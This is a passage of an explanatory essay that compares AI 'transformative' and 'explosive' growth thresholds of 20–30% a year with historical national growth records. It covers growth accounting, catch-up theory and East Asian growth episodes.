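# The fastest national growth on record and what it implies for AI growth thresholds

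## Growth rates and the AI thresholds under test

Economic growth is the yearly percentage increase in the goods and services an economy produces. Rich countries today grow by about 2% a year and the world as a whole by about 3%. Some people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) expect much faster growth, and several define AI as "transformative", or growth as "explosive", once the world economy grows by roughly 20% or 30% a year.

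Countries have at times grown very fast without AI. Poor countries have copied the methods of rich ones, defeated countries have rebuilt their cities and factories, governments at war have put idle workers and plants to use, and small states have found oil. Reading a growth figure as a sign of AI therefore requires knowing how far above these records a threshold must be to rule out the older causes, and how many years fast growth lasted before it faded. Both questions require some care about what a growth rate measures.

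### What the figures count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. The flour in a loaf of bread isn't counted separately because the price of the loaf already includes it. Under the conventions in the International Monetary Fund's *Measuring GDP*, GDP covers whatever is produced within a country's borders, so a German company's plant in the United States adds to American GDP. It omits unpaid work, so bread that a baker makes for his family adds only the price of the ingredients. It also doesn't subtract wear and tear on machines and buildings. An economy can therefore record growth by moving work from the household to the market, or by wearing out its equipment.

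Statistical agencies adjust GDP for inflation. If spending on a country's output rises by 6% while prices rise by 4%, real GDP, the value of output with price changes removed, grows by about 2%. Growth without qualification means real GDP growth. GDP per capita is GDP divided by population, so its growth rate is roughly GDP growth minus population growth. A country with record GDP growth can therefore have much more ordinary growth per person. If GDP grows by 7% and the population by 2%, GDP per capita grows by about 5%.

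Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP, or equivalently the world's population multiplied by average income. Tom Davidson wrote *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as a plain-language companion to a longer report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). In the companion, he notes that many economists split GWP growth into three parts: population growth, catch-up growth, and growth in GDP per capita at the frontier. The frontier is the country or group of countries with the highest technology and income, and GDP per capita there has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Catch-up growth is what poorer economies achieve by adopting existing technology.

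Adding up GDP across countries requires a common currency. Market exchange rates make poor countries look smaller than they are, because services that can't be traded across borders, such as haircuts, cost much less in Bishkek than in New York. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates correct for such price differences, and according to the IMF they make the dollar GDP of most emerging and developing economies two to four times as large. PPP also raises measured world growth, because it gives more weight to poorer countries, which currently grow faster. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) puts world growth in 2025 at 2.9% with market exchange rates and 3.5% with PPP weights. The IMF, which uses PPP weights, also puts it at 3.5%, and in October it forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

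### Compounding and doubling times

Growth compounds because each year's percentage increase applies to a total that includes the earlier increases. An economy growing at an annual rate *g* reaches (1 + *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> times its original size after *n* years, and it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Ten years of 10% growth make an economy 2.6 times as large, compared with twice as large if growth did not compound.

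| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 7% | 10 years | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

A common shortcut for finding the doubling time is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works well at ordinary rates but is less accurate at high ones. At 30%, it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *The Rule of 70* illustrates compounding with China, where living standards grew roughly 7% a year and doubled about once a decade for forty years. Forty years of 7% growth multiplies income about fifteenfold. At 30% a year, income would grow nearly as much in ten years.

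A growth rate for a single year means something different from the same rate averaged over a decade. A country that grows by 30% in one year and by 3% in each of the other nine ends the decade 1.7 times as large, which is an average of 5.4% a year. A simple average of yearly rates also misleads when output swings. An economy that shrinks by half and then grows by half ends up a quarter smaller, though its two rates average zero. The compound average is a sounder measure because it is the steady rate that would have led from the first year's output to the last.

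Territory also matters, because world growth is an average of national rates weighted by the size of each economy. A country with 1% of world output that grows by 30% adds 0.3 percentage points to world growth. If half of the world economy grew by 3%, the other half would have to grow by 57% for GWP to grow by 30%. The World Bank estimates that in 2025 the United States grew by 2.1%, China by 5.0%, India by 7.7% and Ethiopia by 9.2% (the last two by fiscal year), while the world grew by 2.9%. The highest annual world growth since 1961 was 6.6%, according to *World Full Year GDP Growth* from the data aggregator Trading Economics.

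### The thresholds in their authors' words

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 episode of the AXRP podcast, she described it as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Because impact is hard to measure, her draft report turned it into a growth rate. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* reproduces her definition, which is software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming people use it wherever it is profitable. The world economy grows at 2 to 3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration means 20 to 30% a year. Cotra added that the world economy would more than double within four years of such software's arrival. That fits the lower end of the range, since output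 growing at 20% a year multiplies by 2.07 in four years.

Because of the assumption about profitable use, this definition describes a technology and only indirectly an economy. If governments kept such software out of most workplaces, it would still count as transformative even though it had little effect on GWP.

Davidson dropped that condition. He defined "explosive growth" as "> 30% annual growth of gross world product (GWP)", whatever the cause, and asked whether AI could bring it about by 2100. That rate is far above ordinary forecasts. In the most recent and comprehensive expert survey he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that GDP per capita would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100.

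Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, included a minimum duration in his definition of explosive growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate with the economist Matt Clancy, he defined it as "a minimum of tenfold the annual growth rate observed over the past century", lasting at least ten years. Davidson's definition has no minimum duration, and Cotra's remark about doubling implies about four years. A later paper, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), gives a one-year definition. It requires real GWP above 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries from a crash.

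The threshold implied by a tenfold increase in growth depends on the baseline. Davidson starts from world growth of 3% and gets 30%. Clancy starts from 2% growth in GDP per capita and gets 20%, and Besiroglu also gives about 20%, for GWP. A decade of growth at 20% makes an economy 6.2 times as large, compared with 13.8 times at 30%. Clancy estimates that ten years at 20% would compress about 90 years of progress at 2%, which in the past was enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. The baseline also depends on how countries are added up, since ten times the World Bank's two figures for 2025 would be 29% or 35%.

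The 30% figure remains in use. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (February 2026) bases one of its scenarios on Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. In that scenario, world GDP grows by 15% in 2027 and by 30% in every year from 2028. Other recent work uses lower numbers. In a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model an "extreme" case in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth then rises to 15% a year, which is still below Cotra's threshold.

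Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use "explosive" in a second sense, to mean superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. An economy whose growth rose from 2% to 3% and then to 4% a year would be on such a path, but one that grew by a steady 30% a year for decades would not.

Whether growth crosses a threshold also depends on what counts as output. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's draft, the economist Anton Korinek asked "growth in what?" and pointed out that economists define GDP from a human-centred point of view. If AI systems mostly produced things for other AI systems, a total that values output by what people buy could miss much of the activity. Erdil and Besiroglu address part of this problem by defining output as what statistical agencies would record under conditions at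 least as good as those in today's frontier economies, with new products included.

### Why a tenfold rise

Cotra took the factor of ten from the Industrial Revolution. GWP growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850, and she defined transformative AI as software that would cause another tenfold increase. Davidson looked further back, using a series in which GWP growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold steps took thousands of years and the second a few hundred, so a naive extrapolation puts the next, to 30%, within decades.

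Davidson also proposes a mechanism. For most of history, he argues, new ideas allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, which broke this loop, and growth at the frontier steadied. AI systems that could do research would restore the loop, since a richer economy can build more of them.

The pattern supports the threshold less strongly than it appears to. The figures for ancient output are very uncertain, as Davidson acknowledges. Comparing growth rates by ratio also makes the steps look more alike than they are, since the two earlier steps added about 0.3 and 2.7 percentage points and the next would add 27. Either way, the threshold comes from the long-run growth of the whole world, so its distance from the fastest growth of any single country is partly accidental and may not be large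 enough.

### Other ways to cross a threshold

Besiroglu argues that very fast growth from AI is harder to dismiss out of hand because China, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong grew at double-digit rates during catch-up. Clancy grants that a few such cases came close to the rates being debated, but replies that economists do not usually attribute them to a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy. Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI can do the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy puts it at 10 to 20%.

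Clancy's reply also affects how to interpret a threshold. If countries have reached 10% growth by copying foreign factories, then 10% growth in a poor country is almost no evidence about AI. The same is true of a country that is repairing bombed railways or has just opened an oil field. These cases are false positives, in which growth crosses the threshold for reasons other than AI doing people's work. AI can also cause a false positive. The IMF credits the AI boom with offsetting part of the damage from high oil prices in 2026, and a small country that makes chips for that boom could grow very fast through exports while its own offices and factories worked much as before.

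The problem is more serious for smaller territories and shorter periods. World growth of 20% would be three times the best year since 1961, and older causes would have to operate almost everywhere at once to produce it. The margin is far smaller for one country in one year, so a world threshold loses most of its protection when a forecaster applies it to a national figure. Catch-up growth reaches more of the world than any other older cause, because most people live in countries well below the frontier.

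## Why catching up is faster than leading, and why it ends

Catch-up growth can be several times as fast as growth at the frontier, but it ends once a country has adopted everything the leaders have and must wait for them to invent more. How fast a country catches up, and for how long, depends on where the extra growth comes from.

### Splitting growth into its sources

Economists divide growth among its sources with a method called growth accounting, whose historical results Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, review. It starts from an equation that relates a country's output *Y* to its capital *K* (machines, buildings, roads) and its labour *L*:

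*Y* = *A* × *K*<sup>α</sup> × *L*<sup>1−α</sup>

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, usually about a third, and *A* is total factor productivity (TFP), the output that a country gets from given amounts of capital and labour. In growth rates the equation becomes a sum:

output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + TFP growth

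Britain between 1830 and 1860 is a simple example, with land as a third input. Capital grew by 2.9% a year and had a share of 0.35, so it contributed 1.02 percentage points. Labour grew by 1.1% with a share of 0.5 and contributed 0.55 points, and land contributed 0.02. Output grew by 2.3% a year, and the three inputs account for 1.59 points of that, which leaves 0.71 points for TFP.

TFP growth is what remains after subtracting the other terms, so it includes better organization and the movement of workers into better jobs as well as new technology. It also includes any error in the output figures. For Britain between 1800 and 1830, estimates of annual output growth have fallen from 2.7% to 1.6%, and estimates of TFP growth from 1.45% to 0.37%.

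Errors of this kind matter for growth records because fast growth changes prices quickly. *Alexander Gerschenkron* (Fishlow, 2003) recounts how Gerschenkron, an economic historian, showed in 1951 that the official index of Soviet industrial production greatly overstated growth. The index valued later output at the prices of 1926–27, when machinery was still scarce and expensive, so it gave too much weight to the fastest-growing goods, even though the underlying statistics were not false.

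Dividing output by hours worked gives a version of the equation that is better for comparing countries. Output per hour then grows through more capital per hour, better education, or TFP. Crafts and Woltjer give these figures for Japan, which was catching up, and the United States, which was at the frontier (in percentage points a year):

| | Output per hour | From capital | From education | From TFP |
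|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1950–74 | 7.10 | 2.49 | 0.51 | 4.10 |
| United States, 1950–74 | 2.71 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| Japan, 1974–90 | 3.52 | 1.60 | 0.33 | 1.59 |
| United States, 1974–90 | 1.31 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

In the first period Japan grew 4.4 points a year faster than the United States. TFP accounts for 2.4 points of the difference, capital for 1.9 and education for 0.1.

### Where the speed comes from

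Robert Solow's 1956 growth model predicted that poorer countries would grow faster than rich ones and that capital would flow to them (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian 2026, in *Research*). Capital has diminishing returns, so it earns more where it is scarce. With a capital share of one third, doubling the capital behind each worker raises output by only 26%. A country with the same technology as the frontier but a tenth of its capital per worker would earn about 4.6 times as much on an additional machine as the frontier would. Its investment would therefore produce more growth, but this advantage would fade as it built up capital.

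Scarce capital can't be the whole explanation, though. If it alone caused a tenfold gap in income, the poorer country would have a thousandth of the frontier's capital per worker, and the return on a new machine there would be a hundred times as high. No poor country offers returns close to that. Poor countries must also use less productive methods, so they can also grow by adopting better ones.

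Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that countries that industrialize late do so in a different way and at a different speed from the pioneers. In Fishlow's summary, late starters found substitutes for what they lacked. German industry got its capital from large banks, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state played a larger role. The more backward the country, the more its industry relied on borrowed technology and large plants, and the sharper its growth spurt.

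*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains how borrowing technology speeds up growth when a country replaces old equipment. Suppose that in 1950 two countries each replace a steel mill built in 1930. The leader built its mill with the methods of 1930, so it gains twenty years of progress. The follower built its mill with the methods of 1910, so if it installs the best equipment available, it gains forty years of progress in a single investment.

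Better equipment also makes investing more profitable, so followers tend to build up capital faster. Growth accounting attributes the resulting growth to capital, although it would not have happened without the technology. The split between capital and TFP is therefore less informative than it looks, which is one reason economists still dispute how much of East Asia's growth came from TFP.

Much of the gap also lay in how well countries used what they had. Crafts and Woltjer reproduce estimates that split TFP in 1960 into technology and efficiency, where efficiency is how fully a country exploits the methods suited to its level of capital. Italy had 94% of American technology and 71% of American efficiency, which gave it 67% of American TFP. By 1985 Western Europe had closed a good part of the efficiency gap. A country can do this without inventing anything, by letting better firms expand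 or opening markets to competition.

Moving workers out of farming adds to growth in a similar way. Suppose a farm worker produces 1 unit a year, a factory worker produces 4, and 80% of workers are on farms. Average output is 1.6 units. If the farm share falls to 10%, average output rises to 3.7 units, even though neither farms nor factories have improved. Spread over thirty years, the move adds 2.8 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker, but a country can make it only once.

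Measured contributions are smaller than in this example but still large. One set of estimates that Crafts and Woltjer cite puts them at 1.4 percentage points a year in Italy, 1.2 in Spain and 0.9 in West Germany during the postwar boom. Workers' move off the farms contributed more to growth if farms had more workers than they needed, because farm output then barely fell when people left. For Spain between 1950 and 1974, allowing for this raises another estimate from 0.6 to 2.4 points.

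### The catch-up budget

Each of these sources shrinks as a country uses it, which gives catch-up growth a finite budget. Its size depends on the gap in income per person. Suppose that a country has income *y* and grows at rate *g*, while the frontier has income *Y* and grows at rate *f*. The country draws level when *y* × e<sup>*gt*</sup> = *Y* × e<sup>*ft*</sup>, so the number of years is

*t* = ln(*Y* / *y*) / (*g* − *f*)

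If a country has one tenth of frontier income and grows 9% a year while the frontier grows 2%, it catches up in ln(10) / 0.07 ≈ 33 years. If it grew 30% a year, it would catch up in about 8. These rates are compounded continuously, so 30% amounts to 35% over a full year. At 30% compounded annually, catching up takes about 9.5 years.

| Starting income (share of frontier) | Years at 5% | Years at 9% | Years at 15% | Years at 30% |
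|---|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 100 | 43 | 23 | 11 |
| One tenth | 77 | 33 | 18 | 8 |
| One quarter | 46 | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| One half | 23 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

A frontier economy has no gap to close, so it can't grow by catching up. The calculation excludes population growth, which can keep adding to a country's GDP growth after convergence.

The formula limits how long catch-up lasts but not how fast it can go. Any speed limit has to come from the sources of growth. With a capital share of one third, for example, a country relying on capital alone would have to increase its capital stock by 90% a year for output to grow by 30%.

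Constant growth up to the moment of convergence is also too generous an assumption, because the advantage fades along the way. The economist Robert Lucas (2007), in *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution*, fitted a curve to the growth of economies that were open to trade between 1960 and 2000. On this curve, potential growth in GDP per capita is

2% × (frontier income / own income)<sup>2/3</sup>

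A country with 30% of American income could grow by about 4.5% a year. For a country at one tenth of frontier income, the formula gives 9.3%, close to the rate in the example above, but growth falls to 6.4% after ten years and 5.0% after twenty. The country reaches only 35% of frontier income after 33 years and half after 56. The curve describes typical growth in open economies, not the maximum, and both South Korea and Hong Kong grew faster than Lucas's model implies.

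Japan's slowdown after 1974 fits this pattern, although not all of it came from a shrinking gap. American growth in output per hour also halved. The difference between Japan's growth rate and America's is a better measure of catch-up, and it fell from 4.4 percentage points a year to 2.2. Abramovitz thought that catch-up growth need not fade steadily. A country's schools and institutions may improve as it grows, and its consumers come to want the same goods as consumers in the leading country, which makes the leader's technology easier to use.

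Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) model catch-up growth over the long run in *Technology and Economic Development*. In their model, every country ends up growing at the frontier's rate, because one that kept growing faster would run out of technology to adopt, and one that kept growing more slowly would fall so far behind that adoption became easy. Weak schools, poor management and barriers to new technology determine how far below the frontier a country settles, and the gap need not close.

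### The pace of the leaders

According to Lucas, GDP per capita at the frontier has grown at a steady 2% a year since the nineteenth century. Growth in US output per hour has varied more. Crafts and Woltjer's figures range from 1.3% a year in 1974–90 to 3.3% in 1913–50, so even the fastest of these periods had less than half Japan's growth rate in 1950–74.

One reason leaders grow slowly is that a new technology starts out as a tiny part of the economy. Steam power contributed about 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Its contribution reached about 0.3 points only later in the nineteenth century, when high-pressure engines came into general use, and it peaked nearly a hundred years after James Watt's patent. Electricity added at most about 0.4 points a year in the United States in the 1920s. Computers, software and telecommunications contributed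 the most, at 1.5 points a year between 1995 and 2004. A follower can skip much of the wait because it imports a technology after others have made it cheap and reliable.

To go from 2% growth to an AI threshold of 20%, a rich country at the frontier would need a contribution to growth about twelve times as large as the one information technology made in its best years.

### Why later starters grew faster

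If the size of the gap sets the potential for growth, a country that starts later should grow faster, because the leaders are further ahead by then. Parente and Prescott's *Barriers to Riches* gives data, reproduced by Lucas, on when 50 countries reached a GDP per capita of $2,000 (in 1990 dollars) and how many years they then took to reach $4,000. Early industrializers such as Britain and the Netherlands took more than 50 years, which is growth of less than 1.4% a year. Countries that reached $2,000 after 1950 took 10 to 20 years, which is growth of 3.5 to 7% a year.

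The sample exaggerates the pattern because it includes only countries that had reached $4,000 by 1990. A country that reached $2,000 in 1970 is included only if it doubled its income within twenty years, so slow late starters are missing. The selection is less of a problem for countries that reached $2,000 around 1950, because they had forty years to double their income. The late starters in the sample took twenty years or less.

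In Lucas's formula, a poor country that starts catching up later can grow faster. He put the leader's income in 1960 at $12,000, so a country with $2,000 in that year had potential growth of 6.6%. If the country had stayed at $2,000 until the leader's income reached $24,000, about 35 years later, its potential growth would have been 10.5%. As long as some countries stay poor while the leader's income rises, the next country to take off could therefore beat today's growth record, and a threshold just above that record could become too low.

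Faster growth at the frontier would raise poorer countries' potential growth even more, because the formula makes a follower's growth a multiple of the leader's. If AI raised frontier growth to 6% a year, a country at one tenth of frontier income would have potential growth of 28%. That figure is far outside the range of Lucas's data and ignores poorer countries' slower adoption of AI, but it means that AI in rich countries could cause a burst of growth elsewhere through ordinary copying.

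A larger gap doesn't help a country that can't yet use the technology. The formula wrongly implies that the poorest countries should grow fastest. Lucas asked who in a largely illiterate farming society could absorb the new methods. He added a farm sector to the model and assumed that foreign technology arrives in cities. An economy resembling Thailand or Indonesia in 1960 would have grown by 11% in its first year if cities played no such role. When they do, the economy falls further behind for five years and then speeds up, and its growth peaks at just over 5% after 25 years. When Lucas strengthened the role of cities, the take-off came later, and it was faster because the gap had grown in the meantime.

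### Countries that did not catch up

Most poor countries have not behaved as the simple theory implies. Lucas plotted growth in GDP per capita from 1960 to 2000 against initial income for 112 countries. The rich ones all grew by close to 2% a year, while the poor ones ranged from the East Asian "miracles" to countries whose incomes fell. In an earlier essay, *The Industrial Revolution* (2004), Lucas calculated that world output per person grew by 2.3% a year over the same period, only slightly faster than in the leading economies. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the distribution of income across countries has been largely stable since the 1950s.

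Early evidence for catch-up looked better than this because of how researchers chose the countries. Abramovitz studied 16 industrial countries and found a rank correlation of −0.97 between productivity in 1870 and growth over the next 109 years, which is almost perfect catch-up. But all 16 had become rich by the time anyone compiled the data. Lucas's *On the mechanics of economic development* reports that when J. Bradford De Long instead chose the countries with the highest incomes at the start, their incomes diverged. Even among Abramovitz's 16, catch-up was strong only in the quarter-century after the Second World War.

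Defenders of the theory reply that a gap creates only the potential for fast growth. Abramovitz held that a country must be technologically backward but "socially advanced", with the education and institutions to use new methods, though he admitted that nobody knew how to measure this "social capability". Parente and Prescott blame barriers that protect established firms and workers from competitors with better technology. Lucas relies on a classification of countries as open or closed to trade and sets the closed ones aside. All three replies risk being circular, because it is easy to find bad institutions in a country after it has failed to grow.

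Postwar Europe offers a fairer test, because Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland had about the same incomes as southern Europe in 1950. Over the next two decades their output per hour grew 2.4% to 3.6% a year, while in Italy, Portugal and Spain it grew 5.3% to 6.7% a year from 1950 to 1974. The comparison strongly suggests that communist rule held growth back, but it can't separate the effect of central planning from that of closed trade.

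Available technology may also suit rich countries better than poor ones. Innovators mostly work in rich countries and improve methods that need a lot of capital. Better high-speed trains, for example, don't make rickshaw drivers more productive. Crafts and Woltjer cite an estimate that developing countries in 1990 were no more productive than countries with similar capital per worker had been in 1820. In a survey of twentieth-century growth, Crafts and O'Rourke attribute the divergence between countries to the direction of innovation, along with institutions and geography.

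In Nancy Stokey's model from *Catching up and falling behind* (2015), the poorest countries can't grow modestly for long. They either adopt policies that start a transition towards the frontier's growth rate, or stagnate and fall ever further behind. A poor country's growth can therefore jump within a few years of a change in policy, even without new technology at the frontier.

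## The East Asian record in national accounts

Most of the poor economies that began growing fast and kept it up for decades are in East and Southeast Asia. The best-known list of them, in the Commission on Growth and Development's *The Growth Report* (2008), has 13 economies whose GDP grew by an average of 7% a year or more for at least 25 years since 1950. Four of them are Botswana, Brazil, Malta and Oman. The table gives the other nine, all in East and Southeast Asia, with dates and incomes from the IMF (2008).

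| Economy | Fast-growth period | Income per person at the start | Income per person in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–83 | $3,500 | $39,600 |
| South Korea | 1960–2001 | $1,100 | $13,200 |
| Hong Kong | 1960–97 | $3,100 | $29,900 |
| Thailand | 1960–97 | $330 | $2,400 |
| China | 1961–2005 | $105 | $1,400 |
| Taiwan | 1965–2002 | $1,500 | $16,400 |
| Indonesia | 1966–97 | $200 | $900 |
| Malaysia | 1967–97 | $790 | $4,400 |
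| Singapore | 1967–2002 | $2,200 | $25,400 |

GDP that grows by 7% a year for 25 years ends up 5.4 times as large. Income per person in Indonesia rose by a factor of only 4.5 in 39 years, because the population also grew and because the fast period ended before 2005.

Seven percent is only the minimum for inclusion, so the list is better evidence of how long fast growth can last than of how fast it can be. The choice of dates also matters. China's period begins in 1961, at the end of a famine that had cut output sharply, so its first years include a rebound. The period also includes a slow stretch between 1968 and 1977, when Chinese GDP per capita grew by 4.3% a year, according to *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014).

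### Eight years at 10%

In *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, Werker (2012) set a higher threshold, looking for eight-year spans in which real GDP growth compounded to at least 10% a year. Eric Werker of Harvard Business School was writing for the government of Liberia, which believed it needed 10% annual growth to meet voters' expectations and wanted to know how other countries had achieved it. He used data for every country in the World Bank's main database from 1960 to 2010. To qualify, a country's GDP had to grow by a factor of at least 2.14 over eight years, which was possible even with a few poor years. He joined qualifying spans into one episode if they overlapped or lay less than two years apart.

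He found 33 episodes in half a century, and no country had more than one. Five were in East Asia: Hong Kong in 1960–68, Japan in 1960–69, Singapore in 1962–75, China in 1977–2010, and Macao in 1999–2009, which grew on tourism and gambling. Most of the rest were in countries that exported oil or minerals or were recovering from war. Growth of 6 to 7% was far more common, with 148 episodes by the same method.

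Joining the spans can make a long episode look faster than it was. If an economy grows by 4% a year for four years, by 17% for the next four, and by 4% again for four more, the first eight years average just over 10%, and so do the last eight. The method joins them into one twelve-year episode, although growth over the twelve years averages only 8.2%. China's entry therefore doesn't prove that the country grew by 10% a year for 33 years, although its official accounts do give an average of about 10% for that period.

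The census also has gaps, mostly in East Asia. Its data start in 1960, so it misses roughly the first decade of Japan's boom. It also omits Taiwan, which would very probably have qualified, because the World Bank doesn't publish separate figures for it. Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994), a study of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, reports that Taiwanese output outside farming grew by about 12% a year in 1966–70 and 11% a year in the 1970s.

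South Korea is absent even though the World Bank covers it. By Young's figures, its GDP grew 8.9% a year from 1966 to 1990, close to Werker's threshold but below it. South Korea has since revised its accounts upwards, and in the current series growth averaged about 11% a year from 1966 to 1973, so a repeat of the census today would probably include it.

Werker's method favours countries with growing populations because it uses total GDP. In his double-digit group, the population grew by 2.8% a year on average. At that rate, 10% GDP growth is about 7% growth per person.

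### Growth per person

Pritchett and Summers measured GDP per capita instead. They used the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts built for comparing countries, and a statistical method that divides each country's history into episodes of at least eight years. They list 28 episodes with growth above 6% a year, none of which reached 10%. The table shows the main East Asian cases, with the resulting increase in income in the last column. The rates for South Korea and China each combine two consecutive episodes.

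| Economy | Period | Years | GDP per capita growth per year | Income multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–70 | 11 | 9.0% | 2.6 |
| Singapore | 1968–80 | 12 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| South Korea | 1962–91 | 29 | 6.9% | 7.0 |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 32 | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| China | 1977–2010 | 33 | 8.2% | 13.5 |

China's growth rose from 7.6% a year before 1991 to 8.6% over the next 19 years. South Korea's rose in 1982, from 6.3% to 8.4%. An independent calculation supports the Korean figure. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, found that the average South Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than his parents had been in 1960, which works out at 6.9% a year. Outside Asia, the average gain between the two generations was 72%.

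Whether Japan or China holds the record for the fastest decade of growth in GDP per capita depends on the edition of the Penn World Table. Pritchett and Summers took their episodes from one edition and their forecasts from a later one. In the later edition, Chinese GDP per capita grew by 9.7% a year from 2000 to 2010, faster than Japan's in the 1960s.

### The records by length

The fastest East Asian growth rates over periods of one to eight years are well above the fastest over a quarter of a century or more. The table lists Taiwan for the 24-year period because China's higher rate relies on its official accounts.

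| Length | Economy and years | Growth per year | Measure | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | China, 1970 | about 19% | GDP | official accounts |
| 1 year | China, 1984 | about 15% | GDP | official accounts |
| 4 years | Singapore, 1966–70 | 13.3% | GDP | Young |
| 8 years | Singapore, 1965–73 | 12 to 13% | GDP | official accounts |
| 10 years | China, 2000–10 | 9.7% | GDP per capita | Pritchett and Summers |
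| 11 years | Japan, 1959–70 | 9.0% | GDP per capita | Pritchett and Summers |
| 24 years | Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.0% | GDP | Young |
| 33 years | China, 1977–2010 | about 10% | GDP | official accounts |
| 33 years | China, 1977–2010 | 8.2% | GDP per capita | Pritchett and Summers |

China's economy grew 19% in 1970, one percentage point short of an AI threshold, the 20% at the bottom of Cotra's range. Output had fallen in 1967 and 1968, during the worst disorder of the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against his opponents in the party and the state, and much of the later growth came from getting factories and railways running again. In ordinary times, the region's fastest annual growth was around 15%, as in South Korea in 1973.

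The table leaves out China's official growth figure for 1958, about 21%, which would cross the 20% line. That was the first year of the Great Leap Forward, a drive to industrialize the countryside. Local officials exaggerated harvests and steel output on a huge scale, and famine followed.

Growth falls further short of the threshold over eight years. Singapore's economy was about 2.6 times as large in 1973 as in 1965, while growth of 20% a year would have made it 4.3 times as large. The highest recorded growth rate over 25 years or more is about half of Cotra's lower figure and a third of Davidson's 30%.

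### What produced the growth

The 13 economies on the commission's list differed widely in size and natural resources. According to the development magazine D+C, the commission found that they all made full use of the world economy, kept prices and public finances stable, saved and invested heavily, let markets allocate resources, and had committed, credible governments. Young's data show how much some of these conditions changed during the boom in the four smaller economies, which economists call the Asian Tigers.

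Investment rose the most. In Singapore it went from 11% of GDP in 1960 to 47% in 1984, and in South Korea from about 5% in the early 1950s to nearly 40% in 1991. Taiwan's reached 27% in 1975 and then settled at around 20%. Hong Kong's investment rate, by contrast, barely changed after the mid-1960s, yet its GDP grew by 7.6% a year for 25 years.

More people also went to work. Birth rates fell, which left fewer children for each adult, and more women took jobs. In Singapore the share of the population at work rose from 27% in 1966 to 51% in 1990. That change added 2.6 percentage points a year to growth in GDP per capita, more than a third of the total. In the other three economies it added between 1.0 and 1.3 points.

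Workers also became better educated. The share with at least some secondary schooling rose from 16% to 66% in Singapore, and from about 26% to 75% in South Korea. Young found that better education added about 1% a year to the effective amount of labour in each economy, weighting workers by the pay that people of their age, sex and schooling received.

In South Korea and Taiwan, workers also moved out of farming. South Korea's workforce outside farming grew by 5.4% a year, almost twice as fast as its total workforce. The shift added 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in South Korea and 0.6 points in Taiwan, less than the estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 points for West Germany, Spain and Italy after the Second World War.

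Exports explain why so much investment didn't run into diminishing returns sooner. Fernald and Neiman (2010), in *Growth Accounting with Misallocation*, summarize Jaume Ventura's argument. A small open economy can move into industries that need a lot of machinery and sell their output abroad, where it replaces goods that other countries would have made with their own machines. Returns then fall only as the world's capital stock grows. This works best for small economies, because a country the size of China can flood its export markets.

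Foreign ownership mattered less. By 1990 foreign direct investment made up nearly half of all investment in Singapore and about 1% in South Korea, although the two economies had grown at almost the same rate since 1966.

China's boom combined most of these sources with a change of economic system. In Werker's account, the government replaced communes with household farming in the 1980s, gave state firm managers more freedom, and let Chinese businesses deal directly with foreign ones. A large rural population supplied industry with cheap labour.

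### Perspiration or inspiration

Young used growth accounting to test whether growth this fast must come from unusually rapid productivity gains, as many economists had assumed. His results are below, in percentage points a year. They cover 1966–90 (1966–91 for Hong Kong) and exclude farming in South Korea and Taiwan.

| | Output growth | From capital | From labour, including schooling | From TFP |
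|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan | 9.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

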